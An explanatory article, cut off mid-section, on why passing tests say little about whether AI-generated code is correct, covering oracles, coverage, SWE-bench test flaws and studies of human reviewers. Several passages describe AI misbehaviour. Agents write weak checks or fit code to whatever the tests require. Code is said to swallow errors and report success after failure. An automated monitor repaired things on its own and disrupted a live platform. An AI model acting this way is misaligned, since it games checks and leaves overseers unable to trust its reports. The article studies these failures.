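# What behavioral testing misses when people validate AI-generated code

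## How AI-written code is checked by running it

Behavioral testing means judging a program by running it on chosen inputs and observing what it does, without reasoning about its source code. It has become the usual check on code written by coding agents, which are language models with access to a project's files and permission to run commands. An agent can therefore run the tests, read the results and correct its own work. The person who asked for the program often sees it only after every test has passed. Passing tests are real evidence about the program, but they leave many questions about it unanswered, mostly because of limits that apply to testing no matter who wrote the code.

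### The test-and-fix loop

A person asks for a change, such as a new feature or a bug fix. An AI agent reads the relevant files, sometimes drafts a plan, and writes the code. Then it runs a set of tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with an expected one. If a test fails, the testing tool prints a report, typically with the test's name and the expected and actual values. The agent reads the report, changes the code and runs the tests again. Once they all pass, the code goes to a person for approval or, in some teams, straight into the product.

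Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends giving the agent a check it can run. The agent stops when the work looks finished, and without such a check, the user has to catch every mistake. The check can be anything that gives a readable pass or fail, such as a test suite, a build, a comparison of the output with a stored file, or a comparison of a screenshot with a design. The user can ask for the check in the request or install a script that blocks the agent from finishing until the check passes. Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row, so a run can still finish without passing.

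The cycle is much older than AI. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, described software testing as repeated rounds of running tests, debugging and changing the code. Ideally the rounds would end when the software was reliable enough, but the survey noted that they commonly ended when money or time ran out. Agents reduce the time and money each round takes, so a team can continue until no test fails.

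The tests can come from the user, the existing project or the model. An established project usually has a suite that earlier programmers wrote, and the agent's changes must not break it. For bug repairs, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises users to have the agent write a test that reproduces the bug, to confirm that the test fails for the expected reason, and to save it before any repair begins. The agent must then make the test pass without editing it, a rule that a script can enforce. For new code, Anthropic suggests that one session of the model write the tests and another write code to pass them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agent, Codex, wrote every line of an internal product, including the tests. After five months the product had about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes that others can inspect before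 they enter the project). The team driving the work grew from three engineers to seven.

People start this process by stating what they want, and they may approve a plan. While the agent works, it may ask permission to run individual commands, though Anthropic concedes that by the tenth request users are clicking through without really reviewing. Finally, people review the agent's pull request. According to the documentation of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, GitHub's Copilot agent works in an isolated environment, runs builds and tests, opens a pull request, and revises its code in response to the reviewer's comments. GitHub's *Review Copilot output* tells users to check the pull request thoroughly before merging it. If a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who set the agent to work does not count.

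The amount of code that last reader reads varies a lot, and approvers who read less of it rely more on the tests. *Introducing Codex*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the agent, called it essential for users to manually review all agent-generated code. On Lopopolo's team, people may review pull requests but do not have to, and other agents do nearly all the reviewing. The engineers set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes. Lopopolo warns against assuming that this would work elsewhere without a similar investment in tooling. Anthropic's guide falls in between, with a code owner who approves each pull request but can concentrate on intent and risk because the test output is already attached.

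### A function that passes its tests and is wrong

Suppose an online shop needs a function that works out the shipping charge. The written request has three rules. Shipping costs 5. Orders of at least 50 ship free. Members always ship free. The agent returns this:

```
def shipping(total, is_member):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The function receives the customer's membership status but never uses it. Its two tests cover only customers who are not members, and check that shipping costs 5 for an order of 20 and nothing for an order of 80. Both pass, so the loop ends, and members with small orders will pay 5 for shipping that should be free.

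The *specification*, S, is the written statement of what the program must do, here the three rules. The *program*, P, is the function. A *test* is an input together with a way of judging the result, and T is the whole set of tests. The *oracle* is whatever judges the result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior. In the shipping tests the oracle is a pair of expected values, 5 and 0, but an oracle can also be a rule, another program or a person.

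An *adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough. Zhu and colleagues distinguish its use as a stopping rule, which takes a program, a specification and a set of tests and returns true or false, from its use as a measurement, which returns a number between 0 and 1. Pezzè and Young (2007) define it more practically as a list of obligations. A set of tests satisfies the criterion if every test passes and each obligation is met by at least one test.

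A written specification can fall short of what people want. If the shop's owner also wanted staff to get free shipping but never wrote it down, a program could satisfy S exactly and still not do what the owner wanted. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) distinguish the real requirement, R, from the specification, S, and write W for assumptions about the environment where the program will run. A correct development requires that P satisfy S and that S and W together guarantee R. Tests derived from S check only whether P satisfies S.

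### Passing is weaker than satisfying

Write P ⊨ S for "program P satisfies specification S", and acc_T(P) for "P passes every test in T". If the oracle never rejects a correct result, then

P ⊨ S ⇒ acc_T(P).

A correct program passes the tests, but an incorrect one can too. The shipping function, for example, passes both tests even though it breaks the membership rule.

Tests cover only a sample of a program's possible inputs. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though each took only some tens of microseconds. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can try only a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra drew the well-known conclusion that testing can show the presence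 of bugs but never their absence. He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

The same arithmetic applies if order totals are whole numbers from 0 to 99, each customer is either a member or not, and the charge is always 0 or 5. There are then 200 possible inputs. The specification determines the correct charge for all of them, but the two tests check only two. The other 198 charges could each be 0 or 5, so 2^198 patterns of behavior pass the tests, and exactly one of them satisfies the specification. Nearly all of these patterns are absurd, and no programmer or model would write them, so the count is not the probability that the code is wrong. But some of the wrong patterns come from natural code, like the function above.

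Sion and April state the general point for coding agents: any program that passes the visible tests ends the loop, and far more programs do that than satisfy S. Visible tests are those that the model can run while it works. Held-out tests come from the same specification, but the model never sees them. With T_v for the visible set and T_h for the held-out set, Sion and April define an evaluation gap:

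Δ = Pr[acc_T_v(P)] − Pr[acc_T_h(P)].

The gap between visible and held-out performance is the rate at which an agent's programs pass the visible tests minus the rate at which they pass the held-out tests. A positive gap means that the visible pass rate overstates how well the programs meet the specification. A gap of zero doesn't show that they meet it, because the held-out tests are also a sample, and a program can pass both sets and still violate the specification.

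The other reason passing falls short is that the oracle can accept wrong results. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, separate two properties of oracles. An oracle is *complete* if it accepts every correct result, and *sound* if every result it accepts is correct. Testers generally aim for completeness, though they can miss it by making the oracle too precise, as when it expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects an acceptable 1.3334. Completeness is a weak requirement, since an oracle that accepted everything would meet it. People assume soundness when they say that a program at least works on the inputs they tried, but Staats and colleagues observe that real oracles are rarely sound. An oracle usually checks only part of what a program outputs or stores, so it misses any mistake in the rest.

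### What it takes to expose a fault

Testing researchers use three terms for what programmers call a "bug". Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of course slides from the University of Virginia, defines a fault as a defect in the source code, an error as an incorrect internal state that appears when the faulty code runs, and a failure as incorrect behavior visible from outside. A test exposes a fault only if execution reaches the faulty code, the faulty code corrupts the program's state, the corruption spreads to the output or final state, and the oracle checks the part that is wrong. These four conditions are known as the RIPR model, for reachability, infection, propagation and revealability.

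The slides illustrate the model with a function that should count the zeros in a list but starts from the second item. Given the list 4, 6, 0, it returns 1, which is correct. The internal state was wrong because the loop began in the wrong place, but the skipped item was not a zero, so the answer was unaffected. Given 0, 4, 6, the function returns 0 when it should return 1. Of these two lists, only the second can expose the bug in a test.

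A test can also miss an observable wrong result because it doesn't check for it. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) describes a subscription account that holds 10 and pays a monthly fee of 10. The program should cancel the membership if the balance falls below zero. A small fault planted in the comparison makes it also cancel at exactly zero, so the customer pays and loses the membership. The test still passes because it checks only that the payment went through and the balance is now zero, not whether the membership is still active.

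Du and colleagues then measured how often each condition holds in real code. They planted more than 43,000 small faults in ten open-source projects and analyzed 1.1 million test runs that executed them. Depending on the project, the fault corrupted the program's state in 64.3% to 94.1% of runs, and 84.9% to 92.6% of those corruptions lasted to the end of the test. Even then, tests often passed because their oracles did not detect the wrong state. These rates probably make testing look more effective against subtler mistakes than it is. Much of the corruption took the form of an uncaught exception, which stops the program abruptly, and each planted fault was a small change to a single instruction, whereas an omitted rule leaves no faulty instruction to execute.

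The shipping function has that kind of fault. It charges a non-member correctly for an order of 20, because the missing rule applies only to members. It also handles a member's order of 80 correctly, because the rule for large orders makes shipping free. The charge is wrong only for members who spend less than 50, and they account for 50 of the 200 inputs counted earlier. To catch the fault, a test has to use one of those inputs with 0 as the expected charge. If whoever wrote the test also overlooked the membership rule, the expected charge would be 5 and the test would pass.

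### What coverage measures

The most familiar adequacy criterion is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. A branch is one of the ways execution can go at a decision. In the shipping function, the order of 80 takes the branch that returns 0 and the order of 20 takes the branch that returns 5, so the two tests reach 100% line and branch coverage. They also satisfy path coverage, which Zhu and colleagues define as executing every route from a program's entry to its exit, because the function has only two routes.

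Low coverage is a useful warning even when every test passes, because tests cannot expose a fault in a line they never execute. But coverage measures only which code the tests execute, not whether anyone checks the output. A suite that ran the shipping function twice and checked neither result would also score 100%. Other criteria require more, such as one that counts how many small deliberate faults the tests detect. Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1970s hoped for a criterion that would guarantee a program had no errors if it passed an adequate set of tests, but they soon found that no computable criterion could.

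Code coverage is poor at revealing missing code because it only measures how much of the existing code the tests run. Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives the example of code that calls a function which can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The code handles the fatal error but treats the recoverable error as success. Tests for success and the fatal error produce 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug, but it looks redundant because it doesn't increase coverage.

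A criterion can instead be based on the specification, for instance by requiring at least one test for each written rule. This would require a test of a member's order but wouldn't specify which order to use. A tester who picked a member spending 80 would see a charge of 0, mark the membership rule as tested and accept the function unchanged.

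## The oracle problem in software testing

Every test needs a way to judge its result, and finding a trustworthy one is often harder than running the program. Testing researchers call this the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 passage that the tester Michael Bolton quotes on the blog DevelopSense, Howden described an oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output, such as a table, hand-calculated values, simulation results or an informal description of the requirements. Howden also wrote that testing requires such a mechanism, and many programs don't have one.

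### Programs whose answers nobody knows

Elaine Weyuker wrote about programs that lack an oracle in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). People write some programs because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the output with. Weyuker thought this was the normal situation. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* quotes her view that an oracle is seldom "pragmatically attainable", if it exists at all.

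Testers usually have a partial oracle, which can reject some wrong answers without determining the right one. Few people can multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in their heads, but anyone can see that 7,000,000 is wrong. For the shipping function in the previous section, a partial oracle might require every charge to be 0 or 5, which would catch a charge of 700 or minus 3. But the faulty function returns only 0 or 5, so it passes every time, even when it charges a member.

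Ma and Eisty (2026) argue in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* that the oracle problem matters more now that non-experts rely on AI-generated code they cannot reliably check. A manager who asks a model to write a sales analysis is in much the same position as Weyuker's tester, because the manager is using the program to find a figure they don't already know.

### Where the judgment comes from

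Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. They put 317 under specified oracles, 245 under derived oracles and 76 under implicit oracles. The other 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle is available, which usually means a person has to judge.

A *specified* oracle checks the program against a formal specification, written precisely enough for a computer to evaluate. For the shipping function, the specification could be a single line requiring a charge of 0 if the customer is a member or the total is at least 50, and 5 otherwise. Given a member's order of 20, this oracle would reject the charge of 5 and expose the fault. It cannot detect violations of rules its author left out, such as the owner's unwritten wish to give staff free shipping. It would also accept a function that returned the right charge but emptied the customer's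 basket, because the specification covers only the charge.

Most projects have no formal specification. Where one exists, it leaves out detail, so someone has to work out how an abstract result corresponds to the program's actual output. The specification can also be wrong. Barr and colleagues describe an early system that compared code with equations stating how it should behave. A mismatch meant that either the code or the equation was wrong, and the tester had to find out which.

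Testers without a usable specification can *derive* an oracle from documentation, records of earlier runs, a second program written independently, or a known relationship between several runs. Regression testing assumes that the previous version of a program was right. If the shop already had a shipping function, a tester could require the new one to return the same charges. This would reveal accidental changes but not a mistake that both versions share. If the old function also ignored membership, the two would agree on all 200 inputs. The old function's results may also no longer be correct when the requirements change. If the shop raises its free-shipping threshold from 50 to 60, the old function gives the wrong expected charge for a non-member's order of 55.

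Some tools infer rules from a program's runs. Daikon, for example, starts with a list of candidate rules, runs the program on many inputs and keeps the rules that no run violated. A tool like this could infer from runs of the faulty shipping function that every order below 50 costs 5 to ship, which would turn the bug into a requirement. People can filter the inferred rules by hand, but Barr and colleagues cite an experiment on a set of Java programs in which people misclassified half of Daikon's incorrect rules.

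*Implicit* oracles are easy to apply because they require no knowledge of what the program is for. A crash is nearly always an error, and so is a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. Fuzzing tools feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and report any that make it crash. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, such general checks found anomalies and execution failures in 60% of the web applications examined. But a program can satisfy the rule "it must not crash" while returning any number, including a shipping charge of minus three million. The rule can also be too strict, since a crash may be acceptable, or even the goal, in a system built to find crashes.

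The last resort is a person who decides whether the output is correct. A shop employee who sees a member charged 5 for shipping may remember that members ship free, and may also object to a shipping charge for staff, although nobody wrote that rule down. Someone who doesn't know the shop's rules will accept the charge because it looks plausible. Human judgment is also slow, so researchers have tried to reduce the number of results that people must check and to make the tests easier to read.

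### Errors in both directions

An oracle can miss a fault by accepting wrong behavior or raise a false alarm by rejecting permitted behavior. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* illustrates both with examples from Doug Hoffman, who writes about test automation. A program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 passes a test that checks only whether the answer is 4. A test that requires a network printer to print a page within a minute fails if another computer has just sent the printer a long document, even though the printer is working properly.

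Hoffman argued that both errors are unavoidable, because nobody can fully describe the state of a computer before or after a test. The program that returned 4 might also have corrupted memory, deleted a file or sent an email. A tester can check for some of these effects, but each check changes the machine's state, so the next check no longer examines the system as the test left it.

Barr and colleagues conclude that an oracle cannot in general be both sound (accepting only correct results) and complete (accepting all correct results). In practice, reducing false acceptances often increases false rejections, and vice versa. For example, a test that checks only that an error message appears will accept a misleading message, but requiring exact wording will make the test reject clear messages that are worded differently.

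On DevelopSense, Bolton proposes defining an oracle as a means of recognizing a problem rather than as a judge of correctness. A passing test then shows only that the oracle detected no problem. This is a sensible way to read a pass, but a failure needs the same caution because the test may be wrong. The tests researchers use to compare coding agents often raise false alarms.

### Overspecified tests in SWE-bench

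SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from real changes to open-source projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, usually a bug report, and writes a fix, called a patch. The patch is accepted if it passes a set of held-out tests. Developers wrote most of these tests as part of the original fix, to confirm that the fix worked rather than to accept every fix that works.

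Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call a test overspecified if it requires something the description left open. In one example from Django, a framework for building websites, a date field crashed when someone submitted a very large year, month or day, according to the bug report. The held-out test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which does not appear in the report. A developer could stop the crash by returning the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

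Aggarwal and Hu's scale uses a thought experiment in which competent developers read the description, without seeing the tests or the original fix, and each write a correct fix. The score depends on whether all of those fixes would pass the tests.

| Score | What the tests require | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The behavior described, almost word for word | Clearing a queue leaves items behind; the test clears it and checks that it is empty |
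| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3; the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | An unknown file format should give a clear error; the test demands one exact wording |
| 4 | Details of how the original fix was written | Saving a name with an emoji crashes; the test calls an internal function and expects a question mark in place of the emoji |

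Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each task using only its description and tests, not the original fix. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable fix passes the tests, while a 3 or 4 means some reasonable fix fails. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task as overspecified only if both models scored it 3 or higher.

To check whether the models' scores could be trusted, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks with known answers. They took overspecified tasks, whose tests can reject valid solutions, from two human audits. In the first, three annotators rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 to build SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu used the rejected tasks whose tests all three annotators thought likely to fail valid solutions. The second audit supplied 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro that other researchers had repaired because the tests were too narrow. For tasks known to be fine,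 Aggarwal and Hu chose ones that all three annotators had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved, with differing patches.

Aggarwal and Hu used 138 of these tasks to refine the instructions to the models and set 206 aside for the final check. Of the 206, the two models together flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fine ones (4%). They flagged 97% of the overspecified tasks excluded from Verified, but only 78% of those from Pro. These were clear cases that people had already singled out, so the models' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. Their false-alarm rate on Pro is also unknown, because Aggarwal and Hu found no tasks there that they could safely call fine.

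Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). OpenAI had found similar problems in both. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve, found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, and recommended switching from Verified to Pro. Five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken.

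On Verified, the top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks also tended to be harder, so that gap alone doesn't prove that the tests were rejecting good patches. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged requirements, then reran the tests on 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested fix. They counted a loosened test only if it still failed on the unrepaired code and still passed on the original fix and the patches that had already succeeded. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

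Loosening any test lets more patches pass, and some of these may be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu measured this effect by having the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones, most of them on five tasks. On four of those five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. The comparison supports the view that overspecification caused many of the failures on flagged tasks, though the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges. Some of the loosened tests were also too weak, including one that would have accepted a storage location that nothing in the bug report supported.

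### Reading a pass rate

If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 Verified tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit on what agents lose when the benchmark rejects correct patches. They also cite research on the opposite error, accepting wrong patches. In that research, stronger tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 agents' patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 agents changed rank.

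Simple arithmetic shows why the pass rate alone cannot reveal how many programs are correct:

correct programs = programs that passed − wrong programs that passed + correct programs that failed.

Suppose that 70 of 100 programs pass. If 5 of those are wrong and the tests rejected 15 correct ones, then 80 programs are correct. If 15 of the passing programs are wrong and the tests rejected only 5 correct ones, then 60 are correct. A reader who sees only the pass count cannot distinguish these cases. The two kinds of error could also cancel out, making the total accurate even though the tests misjudged many programs.

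Errors in tests are harder to correct because some are harder to prove than others. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak. It is harder to show that a test is too strict, because a patch that fails may be wrong or may be correct and unfairly rejected, and deciding which requires interpreting an informal description of the problem. A pass can also be misleading when the test requires a detail that the description doesn't contain, since the agent may have guessed the detail, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered it from training data.

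In a test-and-fix loop, where the agent can see the tests, overspecification may not lower the pass rate. The agent can read the required detail in the failure report and change the code to match, even if the user would have preferred the first version.

### Why cheap inputs don't solve the problem

A computer can generate all 200 inputs to the shipping function instantly, but the oracle determines whether any of them exposes the fault. If the oracle checks only for crashes, or compares the function with an older version that also ignored membership, all 200 pass. If the oracle includes the membership rule, 50 fail.

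Staats and colleagues give an example in which the choice of oracle reverses the ranking of two sets of tests. A program should output each number it receives one step later, but it mistakenly stores double the number. One set contains 100 one-step tests, one for each possible input. The other contains a single two-step test with randomly chosen inputs. If the oracle checks only the output, the 100 tests never find the fault, because the doubled number doesn't appear until the second step, while the two-step test finds it 99% of the time. If the oracle also checks the stored number, the 100 tests always find the fault and the two-step test finds it 99.99% of the time.

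Researchers had studied how to generate test inputs for nearly four decades when Barr and colleagues wrote their survey, which noted that none of the advances addressed how to check the outputs. Language models have since made inputs even easier to generate. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes generating inputs that run as increasingly practical, but calls writing checks that capture what a program should do, instead of what it currently does, a fundamental challenge.

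Many of the tests that coding agents add to real projects check little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests that agents wrote between December 2024 and July 2025. In 80.2% of them, the added code had no explicit check or only a weak one, such as confirming that a result existed. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because an agent may have edited a file that already contained good checks. Among newly created files, which had no earlier checks, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

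Banik and colleagues counted a check as strong if, for example, it compared a result with a specific value, even if that value was wrong. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) tested whether models propose the right values, using two small Qwen models and only inputs on which every available accepted solution gave the same answer. The models' expected outputs matched that answer between 28% and 59% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

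## What human checkers examine and which failures they cannot see

When a program has no automatic oracle, the person checking it might read the code, try the program or only glance at a list of passing tests. Researchers have studied this choice by watching people and by asking them. Asking reaches more people, but they may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

### Experienced developers at work

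Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each. The developers had at least three years of professional experience and chose their own tasks. The nine who worked in their area of expertise carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent direct the work, and did not necessarily read its code. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the system.

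The three developers who read less of the code were still skeptical. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and one used a debugger to investigate misbehaving code. But all three checked the results mainly through the program's user interface, so they relied mainly on behavioral testing for code they knew little about. The study had only 13 participants, most of them recruited through the researchers' own networks. They also knew that someone was watching, so developers may review fewer changes in their ordinary work.

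Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers found through AI-related projects on GitHub. On average, they said they had to modify an agent's code about half the time. Five said agents were suitable for producing code that needs no changes or checks, and 23 said agents were unsuitable for this.

### What people say they check

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who practice "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. The sample had 54 each of non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The only people who reported never checking were non-developers.

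It is less clear what these people meant by checking. In all three groups, the median respondent agreed with "I usually run the code once to see if it works". The median respondent also agreed that they test or review the code carefully before using it. Someone who considers a single run a careful test could agree with both.

The groups differed more in what they did when something went wrong. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the model to try again instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. These differences disappeared when Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had used the tools, how many hours they spent vibe coding and how much they coded without it. People who did more coding of their own also checked AI-generated code more often. This is consistent with practice mattering more than job title, but a one-time survey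 cannot establish that practice causes people to check more.

An earlier review by the same researchers, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), gives a bleaker impression. It drew 132 accounts of how people checked their code from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. In 36% of the accounts, people skipped structured testing and review, often because the program ran without errors. They tested or edited the code manually in another 29%, accepted it on trust in 18%, and asked the AI to check its own work in 10%. These shares don't show how common each habit is, because the researchers looked for sources about coding with minimal review and excluded experienced developers who exercised careful oversight. One article could also supply several accounts.

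*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources published up to September 2026. It also concluded that people often accept code because of how it behaves, without reading all of it. But of the 146 sources directly about the practice, only 58 were empirical studies or tool evaluations. The rest were mostly experience reports, opinion pieces and summaries of other work.

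### Confidence in insecure code

People can test a program, see it work and wrongly conclude that it is also secure. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people who had an AI assistant with 14 who did not. On four of the five security-related tasks analyzed, the people with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often, but on every task they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs.

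One participant received insecure code that worked except for a missing line needed to load a library. The participant used the error messages to add the missing line, wrote tests for correctness and submitted the code once it passed them. This was the test-and-fix loop done by hand, and no step in it addressed security.

The security finding was less firm than the study's reputation suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Other experiments have given mixed results. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that an assistant increased critical security bugs by no more than 10%. Asare and colleagues found that 25 students and professionals wrote more secure code with an assistant, but only on the harder problem.

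Two larger or more specialized experiments found no significant effect on security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but did not make it significantly more secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) compared 159 developers who used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Security did not differ significantly among the three groups, although developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Jost and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could have missed a small one.

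The overconfidence finding has held up better. Mousavi and colleagues told participants that they would evaluate the security of the code, yet only two participants considered security in their prompts to Copilot, and many did not recognize that their finished code was insecure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, reports that engineers who use assistants think about security when they review code instead of when they write it, so security depends more on the review.

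### Working programs that their makers don't understand

A review also depends on how well the reviewer understands the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly, and the others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only short, generic snippets. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from extracts included in some questions. Finally, all the students added features to their games with only the chatbot to help.

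The agent group's games met more of the requirements, but these students scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a difference researchers usually call large. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that starting code, the chatbot group did better.

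Two students said they felt no need to review the agent's changes because they could preview the website. Another rarely reviewed them despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for the six who let changes through automatically, but even those seven averaged less than the chatbot group. They had also scored higher than the six on a web programming quiz beforehand, so reviewing may not explain the whole difference between them.

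The experiment covered students, one kind of program and GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models. Balepur and colleagues measured students' understanding, not whether they overlooked faults. Anyone can spot many faults in a preview, such as a game declaring the wrong winner, so understanding matters more for faults that the preview doesn't show.

### Outcomes that only other software can report

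A healthcare platform is an unusually clear example of what someone can and cannot check without reading code. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) interviewed the platform's operator twice and examined six months of project records. She had no formal software training and could not have built the platform without coding agents. A healthcare practice relied on it for note-taking, scheduling and payroll.

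She approved or revised each plan before an agent wrote the code. The change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent, after which she tried it in staging, a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to its data. She also distrusted passing tests, so she had failures recreated to confirm that the tests would catch them.

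Staging worked well for anything she could see. She could open a page or go through a scheduling task and judge whether it behaved as she intended. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished. She relied on reports from other software for these, and the clearest failures occurred there.

Several monitors served as oracles for the backups, in the previous section's sense, but they confirmed only that intermediate steps had taken place, not that a usable backup existed. A step can finish normally and still leave a file that is empty, damaged or impossible to restore.

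An audit, meanwhile, stopped running without producing a failure. If people look only for reported failures, an audit that never runs is indistinguishable from one that finds nothing wrong. A separate report had a similar defect in its arithmetic, because it calculated the pass rate only from checks that had returned a result:

reported pass rate = passed ÷ (passed + failed).

Suppose the system should run 100 checks, of which 80 pass, none fail and 20 return nothing. The reported pass rate is 100% because it counts only checks that return a result, although only 80% of the intended checks passed. For the same reason, the reported rate goes up when a failing check breaks and stops returning results.

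The most damaging incident came from a false alarm. A monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform's operations. A person who received the same alarm might have checked the work first, but the monitor was allowed to attempt repairs on its own.

Ferris and Bonilla found that the operator's checks covered 69 of the 84 items in published security guidance. An item counted as covered if it had a check, and the backup monitors would also have counted as checks. Someone still had to find out whether each check had run and what it had observed. When a reviewing agent was added, someone had to find out the same things about that agent. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

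Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator on one platform and had no comparison to show whether her process reduced defects. Her involvement may also have made the account too favorable. The records include only failures that someone eventually noticed, so they cannot show how many similar ones remained.

### Failures that look like success

In the healthcare case, monitoring software gave false reassurance about hidden parts of the system. A program can also hide a failure in its ordinary output. Suppose the online shop from the first section has corrected its shipping function, which now gives members free shipping. To find out who is a member, it asks another service:

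```
def is_member(customer_id):
    try:
        return membership_service.lookup(customer_id)
    except Exception:
        return False
```

If the service is down, the lookup raises an exception, but this function catches it without reporting it, which programmers call *swallowing* an error. The function then returns `False` as a default, so the shop treats every member as a non-member and charges them 5 for small orders. The program doesn't crash, and 5 is a permitted charge. An employee who tries the website while the service is working will see nothing wrong.

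Coverage can help with this fault, unlike the missing membership rule in the first section, because the last line stays unexecuted unless a test makes the lookup fail. But whoever adds that test must decide what should happen when the lookup fails. If they write the test to require `False`, the swallowed error becomes required behavior. The owner might want that, since a shop may prefer overcharging a few members to stopping orders, but would still want to know that the lookup had failed.

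### Whether AI-written code hides more errors

Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that AI-written code is skewed toward quiet failures, and suggests that training is the cause. People who rate a model's programs probably penalize a crash more than a degraded or wrong result. Models may therefore learn to write programs that keep running when they should stop.

Parris built a static analyzer, a tool that searches source code for known bad patterns without running it, to look for the skew. It looks for problems such as code that suppresses errors or reports success after an operation has failed. Parris ran it on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 attributed to people, matched by programming language and file size. The human files were limited to four per project.

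The agents' files had 0.435 high-severity findings each, against 0.242 for the human files, a ratio of 1.8. The difference went the same way in all three languages, with ratios of 2.3 in Python, 1.9 in JavaScript and 1.4 in TypeScript. It did not extend to every kind of quiet failure, however:

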